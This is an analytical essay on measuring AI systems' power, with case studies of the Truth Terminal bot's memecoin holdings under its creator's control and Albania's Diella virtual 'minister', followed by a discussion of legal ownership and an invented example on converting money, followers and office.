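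By Ayrey's account, the larger sums came from a token that neither he nor the bot had made. On 10 October an anonymous user with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a new memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke). People who make or hold memecoins often give some to a celebrity in the hope of an endorsement. Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it supported the coin, looked at all the possible answers, and approved the post because every answer was favourable.

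Buyers then pushed up the price. By 20 October GOAT had reached $0.52, making the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth $1 million. The price fell sharply when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. It then rose to $0.85, making the bot's tokens worth about $1.6 million. A month after the endorsement, the total supply of GOAT was worth over $1 billion.

Other people sent the bot more tokens, and Walker gives two figures for its peak holdings in 2025, about $50 million and over $66 million. At around a dollar each, the original GOAT tokens would be worth only about $2 million, so later gifts and other coins probably made up most of the total. The total was also partly a paper value. Lazar thought the bot could have sold a good part of its first million or so without moving the price, but trying to sell $50 million of memecoins might well have crashed the price.

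By October 2025 the total value of GOAT had fallen by more than 90%, to about $80 million. The account had nearly 250,000 followers, about 30 times as many as when Andreessen made his gift, but anyone measuring its influence by the token would have concluded that it had almost vanished. The amount of money per follower had also changed. Even the lower figure for the peak, divided by the later follower count, comes to $200 per follower, compared with $6 for the gift.

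It's hard to say how much of the price rise the bot caused. Lazar mentions that a coin launched in honour of another AI account, Fi, didn't take off. This is weak evidence that Truth Terminal's own following and endorsement mattered, since a single comparison could easily be luck. Human speculators also helped raise the price, as did automated accounts that look for popular jokes and promote coins based on them. Some speculators made money from the bot's posts and others lost it.

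Ayrey controlled every step that needed a decision. The bot could not post on X without him, and he sometimes offered it more options if it was about to post something terrible. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among branches of the model's output. Strangers tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which Lazar considered pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey also benefited financially. By late October 2024, he had reported holding 1.25 million GOAT of his own, then worth over $800,000.

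Ayrey based the decision to endorse the coin on the model's answers, and unfavorable answers might have cost him a fortune. He compared the bot to a badly behaved dog that was, in a way, taking him for a walk. In Dahl's terms, the bot seems to have had some influence over Ayrey, and through him over the market, although Ayrey could have stopped any post.

On 29 October 2024, someone used forged documents to impersonate Ayrey to the company that managed his website's domain, took over his personal X account and used it to promote a memecoin. The wallets and the bot's own account were safe, but Ayrey needed three days to recover his account. The attacker did not need to be famous to promote the coin, because controlling the account let them use Ayrey's fame.

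### Why an AI system cannot own property

Truth Terminal legally owned nothing, although people called it a millionaire. Only human beings and legal persons can own property. Legal persons are organisations, such as companies and charities, that have their own legal rights and duties. The law ordinarily treats an AI system as software, so the money the system handles belongs to a person or an organisation.

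Albania's Constitutional Court explained in 2026 why Diella, the AI system that the government calls a minister, has no separate rights in civil or administrative dealings. The judges wrote that the program is not a real person with legal capacity and cannot act independently. It also lacks the independent assets and legal responsibility that a ministry has as a legal person. *24 ore* and other Albanian outlets reported the judgment, and *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the relevant passage.

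Legislators could make an AI system a legal person, as New Zealand's parliament did with the Whanganui River in 2017. Two human representatives act on the river's behalf. In 2024 Utah's legislature barred the state's authorities from recognising an AI system as a legal person. A country that did recognise one would still have to decide whether the system could act for itself or would need human representatives, as the river does.

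In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, a non-profit intended to own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until governments allow AI systems to own things and pay taxes. He had earlier described a different arrangement in a post quoted by IQ.wiki, saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust.

In a trust, a trustee legally owns the money but has to use it as the founding document requires. If the document said to spend it on running Truth Terminal, a trustee who bought a car with it would be breaking the law. But someone must be able to take the trustee to court, and a bot can't sue. For this reason, English law generally rejects private trusts with a purpose but no human beneficiary. Charitable trusts avoid this problem because a public official can enforce them, but running Truth Terminal might not count as a charitable purpose.

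A company can own the wallet and carry on after its founder leaves. Its directors could agree to follow the AI system's recommendations, but in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors must be human, and they could change their minds. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under the rules for limited liability companies, a founder could write an agreement binding the company to follow an algorithm, then resign and leave it with no human members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so he suggested that two companies could own each other. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

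Cryptocurrency could let an AI system control money without owning it, because whoever has a wallet's private key can spend the money. An engineer could store the key so that only the system could use it, and the system could then pay people without asking anyone. It would have no legal claim to the money, though, so it couldn't sue a thief, and a state could pursue the engineer for tax or seize whatever the system had bought.

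Legal ownership arrangements change whose wealth the accounts record, but they can leave the AI system's power the same. If a company owns $50 million and a human director approves each payment, the system can advise but can't spend any money itself. If the director lets it spend $10,000 a day unsupervised, it can spend $3.65 million a year while owning nothing. In 2024, Truth Terminal had a large wallet but could spend effectively nothing without human approval.

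### Diella

Albania's Diella shows that an AI system can have the title of an office without its powers. It began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Corruption in public contracts is a serious problem in Albania, which is trying to join the European Union.

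The president approved a list of 16 cabinet members that did not include Diella, the virtual minister. The president's decree instead made Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running it, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). In a video shown to parliament on 18 September, Diella's avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees.

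The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. It did not rule on the merits, because a majority thought that the decrees set no general rule the court could review and that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. But the judges also said that Diella was a data-processing platform without legal personality, and not a member of the cabinet. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports their view that using AI can't create, extend or transfer public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the official who legally holds the power. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the case, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image because it conflicted with the law on how the government works.

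Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the judges wanted any use of AI in public decisions to have a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone tampered with its data. The judges left the title in place but blocked the powers that normally come with it.

No public record shows that Diella has decided a tender. A year after its appointment, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in procurement was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that staff had only just finished the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Diella has no staff, building or budget of its own. Its video message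 of 17 November 2026, reported in 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026), listed over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, which is the kind of work a help desk does.

In practice, control belongs to Rama and AKSHI, the national agency that built Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors suspect that people at AKSHI rigged tenders for a criminal group, and they have charged its director and deputy director. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that nobody had yet been indicted and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still weakens the idea that software can remove corruption from procurement, since anyone who controls the software could change its data or instructions to favour a bidder.

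Prime Minister Rama has probably gained more from Diella's appointment than Diella has. The communications professor Artan Fuga told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so the opposition debated an avatar instead of his programme. Foreign media also covered the appointment widely. Rama thus turned office into attention with few resources. The government may not have had the right to use Diella's face and voice in this way, because the actress they belong to says she agreed only to the e-Albania assistant. The government denies this, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI*.

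Diella could still acquire real power. In November 2026 Rama presented a centralised procurement model in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Businesses would no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid, because Diella would manage a virtual file on each business (Albeu, *Rama on the new procurement model*). A second AI system, Gjoni, is to join Diella. Rama said people would be able to check the whole process manually, contrary to his first proposal (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*).

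Suppose the system marks 100 bids as risky and officials reject 70 of them. If they would have rejected 30 without the warnings, then M, the increase in the rejection rate caused by the warnings, is 0.40. A company that lost a contract because of an error in its file would care far more about this effect than about the system's title of minister. Manual checks could reduce M, but only if officials have time to make them and are willing to overrule the software.

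Diella complicates the case for separate measures of power. So far, its budget of zero has been a better guide to its influence over tenders than its rank, and an index that gave points for holding office would have overrated it. But if every bidder in Albania came to depend on its files, its budget could still be zero, which would then understate its influence.

### When one total can stand for all power

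A single money total can measure every form of power only under strict conditions. People must be able to convert each form into money and back again. The exchange rate must be the same for every holder and every amount. Conversion must lose nothing, since a 10% loss on each exchange would leave a holder poorer after converting money into followers and back. Converting through an intermediate form must also give the same result as converting directly, or someone could get richer through a series of exchanges that ends where it began.

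The following numbers are invented. Three AI systems operate in a town where $1 million buys either 50,000 followers or one council seat, meaning a councillor who will vote as the system advises. Holders can sell seats and followers at the same prices.

| System | Money | Seats | Followers | Total with every route open | Holdings after a ban on trading seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader | $4 million | 0 | 0 | $4 million | $4 million and no seats |
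| Adviser | $1 million | 1 | 50,000 | $3 million | $2 million and one seat |
| Celebrity | $0 | 2 | 150,000 | $5 million | $3 million and two seats |

When money, attention and office can all be exchanged for one another, the totals rank the three systems correctly. The trader can spend $2 million on a seat and 50,000 followers, which gives it everything the adviser has plus another $1 million. The celebrity could sell everything, match the trader's position and have $1 million left. The mix each system starts with doesn't matter, because its total determines everything it could have.

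Now suppose the town bans the buying and selling of seats. The trader's $4 million is still more than the adviser's $3 million under the old calculation, but it can no longer buy a seat. If the council splits evenly on a new data centre, the adviser's one vote decides the matter and the trader can only advertise. In an advertising contest, the trader would have twice as much to spend, so neither is more powerful in general. The celebrity still outranks the adviser, since it has more of both, but the trader and the celebrity can't be ranked either.

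The town now needs two numbers to measure each system's influence, one for seats and one for everything people can still exchange for money. If it also banned the sale of followers, it would need three. In general, a measure needs one number for each group of forms of influence that people can freely convert into one another.

A route that works in only one direction causes a different error. Suppose systems can buy seats but can't sell them. The trader can still match the adviser, but the celebrity can't turn its two seats into cash. Although the celebrity's total is higher than the trader's, it could raise only $3 million for a $4 million computer that the trader could buy immediately.

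Using a single exchange rate also gives the wrong total when the rate changes with the amount. If the first 50,000 followers cost $1 million and the next 50,000 cost $2 million, an analyst who used the first price would value 100,000 followers at $2 million, although they would cost $3 million. With corporate control, later spending can instead buy more than earlier spending, because the last few shares before a majority can be worth more than all the earlier ones.

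The condition that rates be the same for every holder is the hardest for AI systems to meet. The British politicians got different returns from the same office, but they could all own what they earned. If the trader is software, a person or company has to own its $4 million and can refuse to let the software spend it. The table would show the same total for two otherwise identical systems, even if one could spend freely and the other needed a signature for each payment.
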